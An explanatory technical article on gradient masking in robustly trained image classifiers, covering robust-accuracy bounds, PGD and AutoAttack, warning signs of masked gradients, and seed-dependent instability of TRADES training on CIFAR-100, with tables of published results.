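# Gradient masking in TRADES, IBP and CROWN-IBP image classifiers, and why attacks on them disagree

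## Robust accuracy, attacks and gradient masking

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can make nearly all of them give the wrong class by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Since about 2013, researchers have proposed many training methods meant to remove this weakness. They compare these methods by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within a stated limit.

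Researchers can compute robust accuracy exactly only for small networks. For larger ones, they attack the network and count the images on which the attack fails. A weak attack makes this count too high. Most attacks follow the network's gradient, which measures how fast the network's error grows as each pixel changes. In some networks, adversarial examples exist but following the gradient does not lead to them. This problem is called gradient masking, and it is hard to notice. Its usual symptom is disagreement between attacks, where one attack leaves a network with 80% accuracy and another, under the same rules, leaves it with 40%.

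### Measuring a change to an image

Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let δ stand for the list of changes to all the pixels. Researchers measure the size of δ with one of three norms:

- the ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel;
- the ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the change;
- the ℓ1 norm, Σ |δᵢ|, is the sum of the absolute changes.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a change of 1 in all three. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 can therefore shift every pixel by 0.3 but cannot turn a black pixel white. An ℓ2 limit of 2 allows the attacker to turn four black pixels white, but shifting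 the whole image by 0.1 would exceed it.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attack may change an image. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust networks, takes its budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the image's true class should stay the same.

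A network computes one number for each class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and picks the class with the largest logit. For an image x with true class y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and all pixels between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to a class other than y. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which no such δ exists. An image the network already misclassifies counts as an error, because δ = 0 always satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

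### Upper and lower bounds

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if no perturbation δ within the budget makes the network misclassify it. A successful attack produces a perturbed image, and anyone can check that it is within the budget and misclassified. A failed attack doesn't prove that the image has no adversarial example, because the attack may have missed one. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

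A lower bound needs a proof. For some networks it is possible to show mathematically that no change within the budget alters the class of a given test image, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. So

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

Suppose that an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 test images and a proof covers 350 others. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because the remaining 250 images are undecided. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value for these norms is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. They also warn that certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a certificate guarantees robustness only for the specific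 images it covers.

The inequality also implies that when attacks give different accuracies for the same network, budget and test images, the lowest is the best estimate, provided that the adversarial examples are valid. The higher figures are informative only about the attacks that produced them. An evaluator can get a better estimate by combining the attacks' results for each image and counting the image as broken if any attack broke it.

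A third option is to estimate the lower bound quickly, as the CLEVER score does. CLEVER samples gradients near an image, uses them to estimate how fast the network's output can change, and derives the smallest change to the image that could cause an error. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that this estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. A network with misleading gradients gets a good CLEVER score and survives gradient-based attacks for the same reason, since both methods rely on those gradients.

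### How attacks search

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which is near zero when the network is confident in the true class. Starting from the original image or from a random point near it, PGD repeats the update

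x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · d⁽ᵏ⁾ ).

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k steps and d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a step of a given size. That direction depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ it is the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, up or down. In ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its own length. In ℓ1 it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, which *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found too slow to be practical. The step size η sets how far the picture moves. The projection P then brings it back to the nearest permitted picture. In ℓ∞ the projection clips each pixel. If a pixel started at 0.10, the budget is 0.30 and a step has pushed the pixel to 0.45, the projection returns it to 0.40.

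(The name says "descent" although the attack climbs. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

Running PGD requires choosing a loss, a step size, a number of steps and a number of random restarts, and any of these choices can ruin the result. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps gave no better results. Running many steps, even 1,000, is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong.

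PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which takes ε as given and looks for any error within it. Its natural summary is the attack success rate, the share of images for which it finds an error. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and its natural summary is the median perturbation, the size within which the attack succeeds on half of the images. Minimum-norm results can be converted to fixed-budget results, but not the reverse, because an evaluator who has the smallest change found for each image can pick any ε afterwards and count the images whose change exceeds it. A poor fixed-budget attack reports too few errors, while a poor minimum-norm attack may find an error on every image but overstate the distance to it, so a 100% success rate is little evidence that a minimum-norm attack is good.

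Attacks also differ in what information they can use. White-box attacks can use the network's weights and gradients, while black-box attacks can use only its outputs. SPSA, a black-box attack, estimates a gradient by making small random changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. Since a white-box attacker can also run any of these black-box attacks, robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse.

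PGD adversarial training runs PGD on the training images at every step and trains the network on the results, to minimise the loss under the worst change PGD can find. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed predictions. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes an interval of possible values for each pixel through the network to obtain guaranteed ranges for the logits, then trains on the worst case within those ranges, without using an attack. CROWN-IBP is a variant with tighter bounds.

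### Gradient masking

The term gradient masking comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They used it for defences that produce a model without useful gradients, such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and showed that hiding the gradient does not remove the adversarial examples. In one experiment, they trained a network on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples built from the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those built on a substitute model, trained only on the network's outputs, fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they raised the training budget to 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, so the stronger training did protect the network against this attack.

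Later usage is broader. Goodfellow counts as masking any defence that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless, whether it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way, even if the defender doesn't know this is happening. Unintended masking is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on what it calls obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defence necessarily spoils the gradient, for example through a rounding step or added randomness. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Networks trained with PGD, TRADES or IBP contain no such component, so if their gradients are misleading, training has made them so.

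Three causes account for most of what follows, though they can occur together.

**Saturated loss.** The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ.

If the network gives the true class a probability very near 1, then p_y − 1 and the pᵢ of all the other classes are nearly zero. In exact arithmetic this would not harm an ℓ∞ attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In floating-point arithmetic, however, these tiny values can round to zero, which has no sign.

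*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, reports an image of a mark whose two logits were 49.218 and −48.582. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so every term of the gradient was zero and PGD did not change the image. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. Its wrong-class probability, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, was not rounded to zero, so the gradient was nonzero.

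Dividing the first pair of logits by 10 gives 4.92 and −4.86. This doesn't change which logit is larger, so the network classifies every image as before and is no more or less robust. But the wrong-class probability is now about 0.00006, and the gradient is usable again. Conversely, multiplying a weak network's logits by a large constant can make it appear robust under a cross-entropy attack. Training can have the same effect unintentionally, even in networks with no defence, such as the ballot networks, because a network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its loss further by increasing the size of its logits.

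Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD achieved very little; dividing the logits by a constant was enough to get a far more accurate figure. They also attacked the network with a scale-free loss,

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Any constant factor cancels between top and bottom. On the full test set, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. The cross-entropy attack left 79.67%, and an attack with a version of the scale-free loss left 41.16%. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the second attack also aimed at nine specific wrong classes in turn. Without that refinement, but with five random restarts, the scale-free loss left 44.50%, so the change of loss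 probably accounts for most of the gap. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%. The 79.67% is what an evaluator gets by using the default loss and looking no further.

**Flat regions.** Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. While the input is negative, small changes to it have no effect, so the gradient is exactly zero. Tramèr and Boneh examined an MNIST network trained with PGD adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and found that its first layer had learned threshold filters of the form ReLU(α(x − 0.3)). Most MNIST pixels are black, with value 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker can raise them to 0.3 at most, which never switches the filters on, so they are a sensible defence against that attacker. An ℓ2 attacker can switch them on by raising a few pixels well past 0.3, but the gradient through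 the filters is zero at the starting image, so the attacker can't use it to choose which pixels to raise.

With an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD left this ℓ∞-trained network with 78.1% accuracy on 1,000 test images, while the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 14.0%. In ℓ∞, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, leaving 91.1% against 98.5% for a label-only attack. Gradient masking can therefore depend on the norm, so a check in one norm does not carry over to another. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network directly against ℓ2 PGD. PGD left it with 74.7%, which made it look slightly less robust than the ℓ∞-trained network. But against all their ℓ2 attacks pooled, it kept 71.8% and the ℓ∞-trained network kept 11.3%, so PGD alone ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

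On a **jagged loss surface**, the gradient is not zero, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood. The loss rises and falls over short distances, so PGD gets stuck at a nearby local maximum. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) studied training methods that penalise the logits, either to pull those of different images together or to keep them small. The penalties roughened the loss surface without adding real robustness, and PGD with default settings made the models look more robust than they were. Searching over PGD's settings and using many random restarts made the attack more effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a similar surface in a more recent defence, where the evaluators also had to average the loss over repeated runs to remove the effect of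 randomness in the network. TRADES can produce jagged surfaces even without randomness at test time. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) links these surfaces to training runs whose robust accuracy PGD overstates.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masked gradients, none of which could occur if the attacks were working properly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, and the results for four of them, shown below, help show how these signs behave in practice. The single-step attack takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. AutoAttack is a standard suite of three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

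| Attack | PGD training, ε = 8/255 | Single-step training, ε = 16/255 | Gradient clipping | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 66.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Single step, 8/255 | 35.0 | 77.0 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Single step, 16/255 | 17.0 | 88.5 | 39.0 | 74.5 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 73.5 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 70.0 |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
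| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |

A white-box attack can use everything a black-box attack can, plus the gradient, so if the black-box attack does better, the gradient is unreliable. A CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, originally reported to have 52.4% robust accuracy, is a clear case. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it, the strongest of the suite's three gradient-based attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, reduced it to 20.44%. Because of this discrepancy, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again from 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered the accuracy to 7.40%.

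*Single steps beat many steps.* An iterative attack can take the same step as a single-step attack and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum. This sign seems to be rare. A single step did not beat PGD on any of Gomes's 25 networks, including the ones that mask gradients. Gomes also proposes checking for the opposite sign, where a single step does far worse than stronger attacks. For example, the network with single-step training was more accurate under the single-step attack than on clean images, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The loss of such networks rises steeply very close to the image and then drops, so one large step overshoots the region of high loss.

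*Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.* An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a random direction in a space that large is almost never harmful. If random sampling succeeds where a gradient attack has failed, adversarial examples must be fairly common and the gradient is not pointing to them. Athalye and colleagues refer to sampling 100,000 or more random points per image, while Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000.

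*Some unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success.* With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so every classifier has a robust accuracy of zero. Any accuracy that remains is due to a failure of the attack. Unbounded PGD left the Adversarial Interpolation network with 4.0% accuracy. In the ballot study, one network kept 100% accuracy under an unbounded attack that used cross-entropy loss, but 0% when the same attack used a loss based on the difference between the logits.

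*Larger budgets do not help the attack.* Every change permitted at a small ε is also permitted at a larger one, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed errors. One ballot network had 0% accuracy at a budget of 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The single-step-trained network in the table went from 77.0% to 88.5% under the single-step attack when the budget doubled. A level curve is weaker evidence of masking than a rising one, since it could mean that few images have an error just beyond the smaller budget. On Adversarial Interpolation, doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%. Such a small drop ought to make an evaluator suspicious, and AutoAttack did find many more errors than PGD at the smaller budget.

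The five signs are good evidence of masking, but finding none of them does little to rule it out. The network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates, shows none of the four signs that the table can reveal. PGD beat both SPSA and the single-step attack, the larger budget helped, and the unbounded attack reached 100% success. Yet AutoAttack broke every image, including the 11.5% that PGD had failed to break. Evaluators still take the absence of these signs to mean that there is no masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on a range of classifiers, finds SPSA weaker on all but one type, and concludes that the others do not mask their gradients. That may well be true, but black-box attacks such as SPSA have failures of their own, and SPSA could also look weaker if both attacks had missed the same adversarial examples.

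## TRADES on CIFAR-100: why some training runs mask gradients

TRADES is a standard method for training robust networks, and PGD usually gives a fair estimate of how robust they are. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in a hundred classes, that estimate is sometimes far too high because the network masks its gradients. Whether this happens can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. PGD can therefore badly overestimate the robustness of one network but not of another trained with the same settings and a different seed.

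### The objective and the training loop

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a network's robust error, the share of images on which an attacker can cause a mistake, into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

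Reducing one part can increase the other. In the TRADES paper's toy example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the intervals exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

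Both parts count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces them with smooth quantities. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes for image x, whose true class is y. Training minimises the average over all training images of

−log p_y(x) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ),

where the maximum runs over all images x′ within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x′) ), which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the balance between the terms. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) In their tests on CIFAR-10, a β of 0.1 gave 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% under PGD, a β of 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%, and a β of 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%.

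Computing the maximum exactly is impractical, so the training loop approximates it with PGD. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the loop does the following for each batch of images:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel.
2. It takes ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that increase the KL divergence from the clean prediction, and projects the image back into a budget of 0.031 after each step.
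3. It updates the weights to lower the sum of the two terms.

The PGD search in step 2 would not work without the noise in step 1. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the i-th logit of the perturbed image is pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x). At the clean image, x′ = x, so these derivatives are all zero, as is the gradient with respect to every pixel. A search starting there would never move, the penalty would stay at zero, and TRADES would turn into ordinary training. A little noise moves the starting point away from x. The gradient there is still tiny, but an ℓ∞ step uses only its sign.

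PGD adversarial training doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nonzero at the clean image unless the network is completely certain. Unlike the search in PGD training, the TRADES search ignores the correct label and looks for the largest change in the prediction.

### Same settings, different seeds

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, by Li, Liang and colleagues, compares CIFAR-100 networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of these networks under three attacks. Square Attack is the black-box attack in AutoAttack.

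| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable run's accuracy is 4.31 points higher than the regular run's under PGD but 9.85 points lower under AutoAttack. A researcher who trained several networks and kept the one with the best PGD accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one, and trying more seeds would make this mistake more likely.

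The clearest evidence of masking is that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, broke more images of the unstable network than PGD did, by 16.57 points. This evidence calls for some caution, because Square Attack also beat PGD on the regular run, by 0.15 points. Ten-step PGD is not a strong attack, and a black-box attack with many more queries can match it even when the gradients are good. The much larger gap on the unstable network is harder to explain that way.

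Part of PGD's failure on the unstable run was due to its settings. Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, also follows the gradient, but Croce and Hein designed it to adjust its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. With the cross-entropy loss, this attack reduced the unstable network's accuracy to 19.24%. The network's gradients were therefore misleading but still usable, since a better search with the same kind of loss accounts for 9.48 of the 18.30 points between PGD and AutoAttack. The other 8.82 points come from images that this search missed and another attack in the suite broke.

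### Which settings produce unstable runs

Li and colleagues identify unstable runs by the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, with a threshold of 8 points. The regular run above has a gap of 4.14 points, so the threshold allows for the ordinary difference between a weak attack and a strong one. It would work poorly for networks with very low accuracy, since a network with 7% accuracy under PGD can't have a gap of 8 points however badly PGD fails.

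Each combination of settings had ten training runs. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. The learning rate scales the weight updates, and the batch size is the number of images used for each update. Lower learning rates and higher β also made instability less common, and few runs were unstable at β = 6. Instability was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes.

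Ten runs are enough to establish the difference between batch sizes of 128 and 512, but not to show that a setting is safe. If one run in five were unstable at some setting, all ten runs would still come out regular about 11% of the time. The counts also come from runs that used the same learning rate for every batch size. Updates get noisier with smaller batches and with larger learning rates relative to the batch size, so the noise may matter rather than the batch size itself.

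PGD was more likely to overstate the robustness of networks trained with a low β. This is a little surprising, because a lower β gives the robustness penalty less weight, which one might expect to make a network simply less robust and easy for PGD to break. An evaluator who lowers β to regain some clean accuracy and then tests with PGD alone may therefore greatly underestimate how much robustness was lost.

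### Inside an unstable run

Li and colleagues use two measurements to find out why PGD fails on these networks. Both use only PGD's path and need no second attack.

The first is the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed as a test of whether an attack has finished its work. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image, and δ the change made so far. For an ℓ∞ budget,

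FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩ = Σ |gᵢ| · (ε − δᵢ · sign(gᵢ)).

Each pixel contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it could still move in the direction that increases the loss. A pixel with a gradient of 2 that has already moved by ε in that direction contributes nothing. If it has moved by ε in the opposite direction, it contributes 2 × 2ε = 4ε. The sum is how much more the loss would increase if every pixel moved its remaining distance and the gradient stayed the same across the whole budget. A high value at the end of an attack means that, judging by the gradient, the loss could still have increased a lot.

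Wang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD adversarial training and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with FOSC. They also followed 20 randomly chosen images through the steps of PGD. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at widely different values. This makes FOSC easier to interpret than the loss, because an evaluator knows in advance what value it should reach.

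The second measurement is the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps of the same attack, ⟨g, h⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖h‖) for gradients g and h. Li and colleagues take it from *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, by Lee, Bae and Yoon. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On a smooth loss surface, PGD keeps moving in much the same direction, so four steps of 2/255 take a pixel to the edge of the 8/255 budget. On a jagged surface, the signs of the gradient keep changing, so pixels move back and forth with little net movement.

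Unstable runs had high FOSC and low cosine similarity, as a jagged loss surface would produce. FOSC grows with the size of the gradient, so a high value alone could just mean that the loss is steep, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

Neither measurement is a general test for masking. If the gradient is exactly zero, FOSC is also zero, which is its best possible value. The ballot networks whose probabilities had rounded to 1 and 0 would therefore have had a perfect FOSC even though PGD left the image unchanged. Cosine similarity is undefined in that case because its formula divides by zero.

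Another symptom appears in the training logs of unstable runs, where training accuracy on perturbed images overtook accuracy on clean images. An attack should lower accuracy, so at this point the training loop was producing perturbations that helped the network classify the images.

In TRADES training, accuracy can end up higher on perturbed images than on clean ones because the search for perturbations doesn't use the label. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the true one a probability of 0.6 on the clean image. One perturbation raises this to 0.9, and another lowers it to 0.3, which changes the prediction. The KL divergence is 0.31 for the first and 0.19 for the second, so the search selects the harmless perturbation. Cross-entropy with the true label is 0.11 and 1.20, so maximizing it would select the harmful one. The search can also turn a wrong prediction on the clean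 image into a right one, which is how accuracy on perturbed images can overtake clean accuracy. This calculation doesn't explain why that happens with some seeds and not others.

(Training with single-step attacks has a related failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly learns to resist the single step while losing its robustness to PGD.)

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack closed again later in training. Li and colleagues call this self-healing. An evaluation therefore holds only for the saved weights that the evaluator attacked, and testing the final weights reveals little about an earlier checkpoint from the same run. This matters because researchers often save and release the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, which is where an unstable phase would be most likely to show up.

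Self-healing also led to a remedy, in which the training loop monitors FOSC and adds Gaussian noise to the training images when FOSC rises above a threshold. This noise is separate from the very small noise at the start of the TRADES search. The paper also recommends changing the settings or training again with another seed. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its images, did not get rid of the problem.

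The normal value of FOSC changes during training, so a threshold on it needs some care. In ordinary PGD adversarial training, Wang and colleagues found that FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). A rise in FOSC alone is therefore not a sign of instability, and a threshold that suits one method or dataset may not suit another.

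Square Attack found adversarial examples that PGD missed, which is direct evidence that the unstable networks mask their gradients. The effects of β, batch size and learning rate were also tested directly, by changing each setting. But the link between a jagged surface and the start of instability is correlational. High FOSC, low cosine similarity and the overtaking of clean accuracy all appear together in unstable runs. Any of them could cause the others, or all could follow from something that nobody measured.

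The best evidence about the mechanism comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who replaced the KL search in the training loop with PGD on the true label and kept the penalty. The instability disappeared. This suggests that the search causes the instability rather than the penalty, and fits the observation that the search can produce harmless perturbations. The replacement both added the missing label and removed the zero gradient at the starting point, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Keeping the KL search but starting it further from the clean image would help to separate the two.

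### Logit pairing, an earlier case

The idea of penalising the difference between clean and perturbed predictions is older than TRADES, and it had already caused trouble. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the distance between a network's logits for a clean image and for its perturbed version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they reported that accuracy under a white-box PGD attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. In the form in which Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write it, the loss for one image is

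L(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x + δ*) ),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, z is the list of logits, D is a distance and δ* is the perturbation that maximises L. TRADES has the same structure, a clean loss plus a penalty on the difference, with two changes. It compares probabilities instead of logits, and it looks for the perturbation that maximises the penalty itself.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released ImageNet network four months later. They sharply lowered its accuracy just by raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code. With up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the network output a randomly chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around test images were sometimes bumpier than those for an undefended network. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the figures in their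 paper came from other networks, which they had not released.

(Goodfellow was also an author of the paper that introduced the term gradient masking, so this was not a mistake by people unaware of the problem.)

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* tested three versions of logit pairing on three datasets. Clean logit pairing (applied to different clean images) and logit squeezing (which keeps logits small) were attractive because they need no attack during training and so take less compute. Adversarial logit pairing uses perturbed images. Each table entry gives accuracy in per cent under PGD with default settings, then under the strongest PGD attack in the study.

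| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 → 4.1 | 2.8 → 0.0 | 12.2 → 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 → 5.0 | 27.0 → 1.7 | 12.8 → 0.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 → 88.9 | 23.6 → 10.7 | 17.2 → 0.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2 → 88.0 | 16.0 → 6.7 | 25.5 → 16.3 |

On MNIST, the stronger attack used much larger steps, 200 iterations instead of 40, and 10,000 random restarts. The restarts mattered a great deal, since PGD with the larger steps but a single start still left the logit-squeezing network with 39.0% accuracy. For some images, only a small fraction of starting points led to an adversarial example, so an evaluator who tried five or ten would probably have found none.

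Adversarial logit pairing did about as well as PGD adversarial training on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10, so the penalty can give some real robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it gave almost no robustness. That resembles the greater instability of TRADES on CIFAR-100, but the comparison is loose because the Tiny ImageNet networks also trained on a different kind of perturbation, aimed at the class the network considered least likely.

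Using the true label to search for perturbations removed the instability in the TRADES runs that Li and colleagues tested, but it doesn't guarantee that every method with this kind of penalty will avoid gradient masking. Logit pairing also uses a label in its search, and it still produced jagged loss surfaces.

### The released CIFAR-10 network

Unlike logit pairing, TRADES has kept most of its reported accuracy under later attacks. Zhang and colleagues released a CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 6 and reported 56.43% accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps. Other researchers have attacked it many times since. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 53.08%, so the original figure was 3.35 points too high, but the results of the individual attacks show no sign that gradient masking caused the difference. The PGD figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Croce and Hein. All use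 a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 84.92 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 55.28 |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss, 5 restarts | 54.04 |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss aimed at 9 wrong classes | 53.10 |
| FAB, a minimum-norm attack aimed at 9 wrong classes | 53.45 |
| Square Attack | 59.43 |
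| AutoAttack | 53.08 |

In the table, a better step size lowers the figure by 1.15 points, a different loss with restarts lowers it by another 1.24, and targeting specific classes lowers it by a further 0.94. The other attacks together lower it by only 0.02. The extra 980 steps in the original evaluation had lowered it by just 0.18 points, so most of that computing time would have been better used on a different loss.

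Square Attack is more than six points weaker here than the best gradient-based attack, whereas on the unstable CIFAR-100 network it was much stronger than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Comparing Square Attack with gradient-based attacks helps determine whether a gap between PGD and AutoAttack is due to masking, since either bad gradients or a weak attack can produce that gap.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacked the same network and got very similar results. The network's accuracy was 55.21% under an attack with cross-entropy loss and 53.27% under the best white-box attack, only 0.19 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack.

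The original paper contains an even larger disagreement. The network kept 81.24% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 81.58% under an attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser, nearly 25 points more than under PGD. Anyone who ran only those two attacks would have concluded that the network was almost immune. The gap probably arises because both attacks were originally designed to keep the ℓ2 length of the change to the image small, and a change can be short in ℓ2 and still exceed an ℓ∞ budget.

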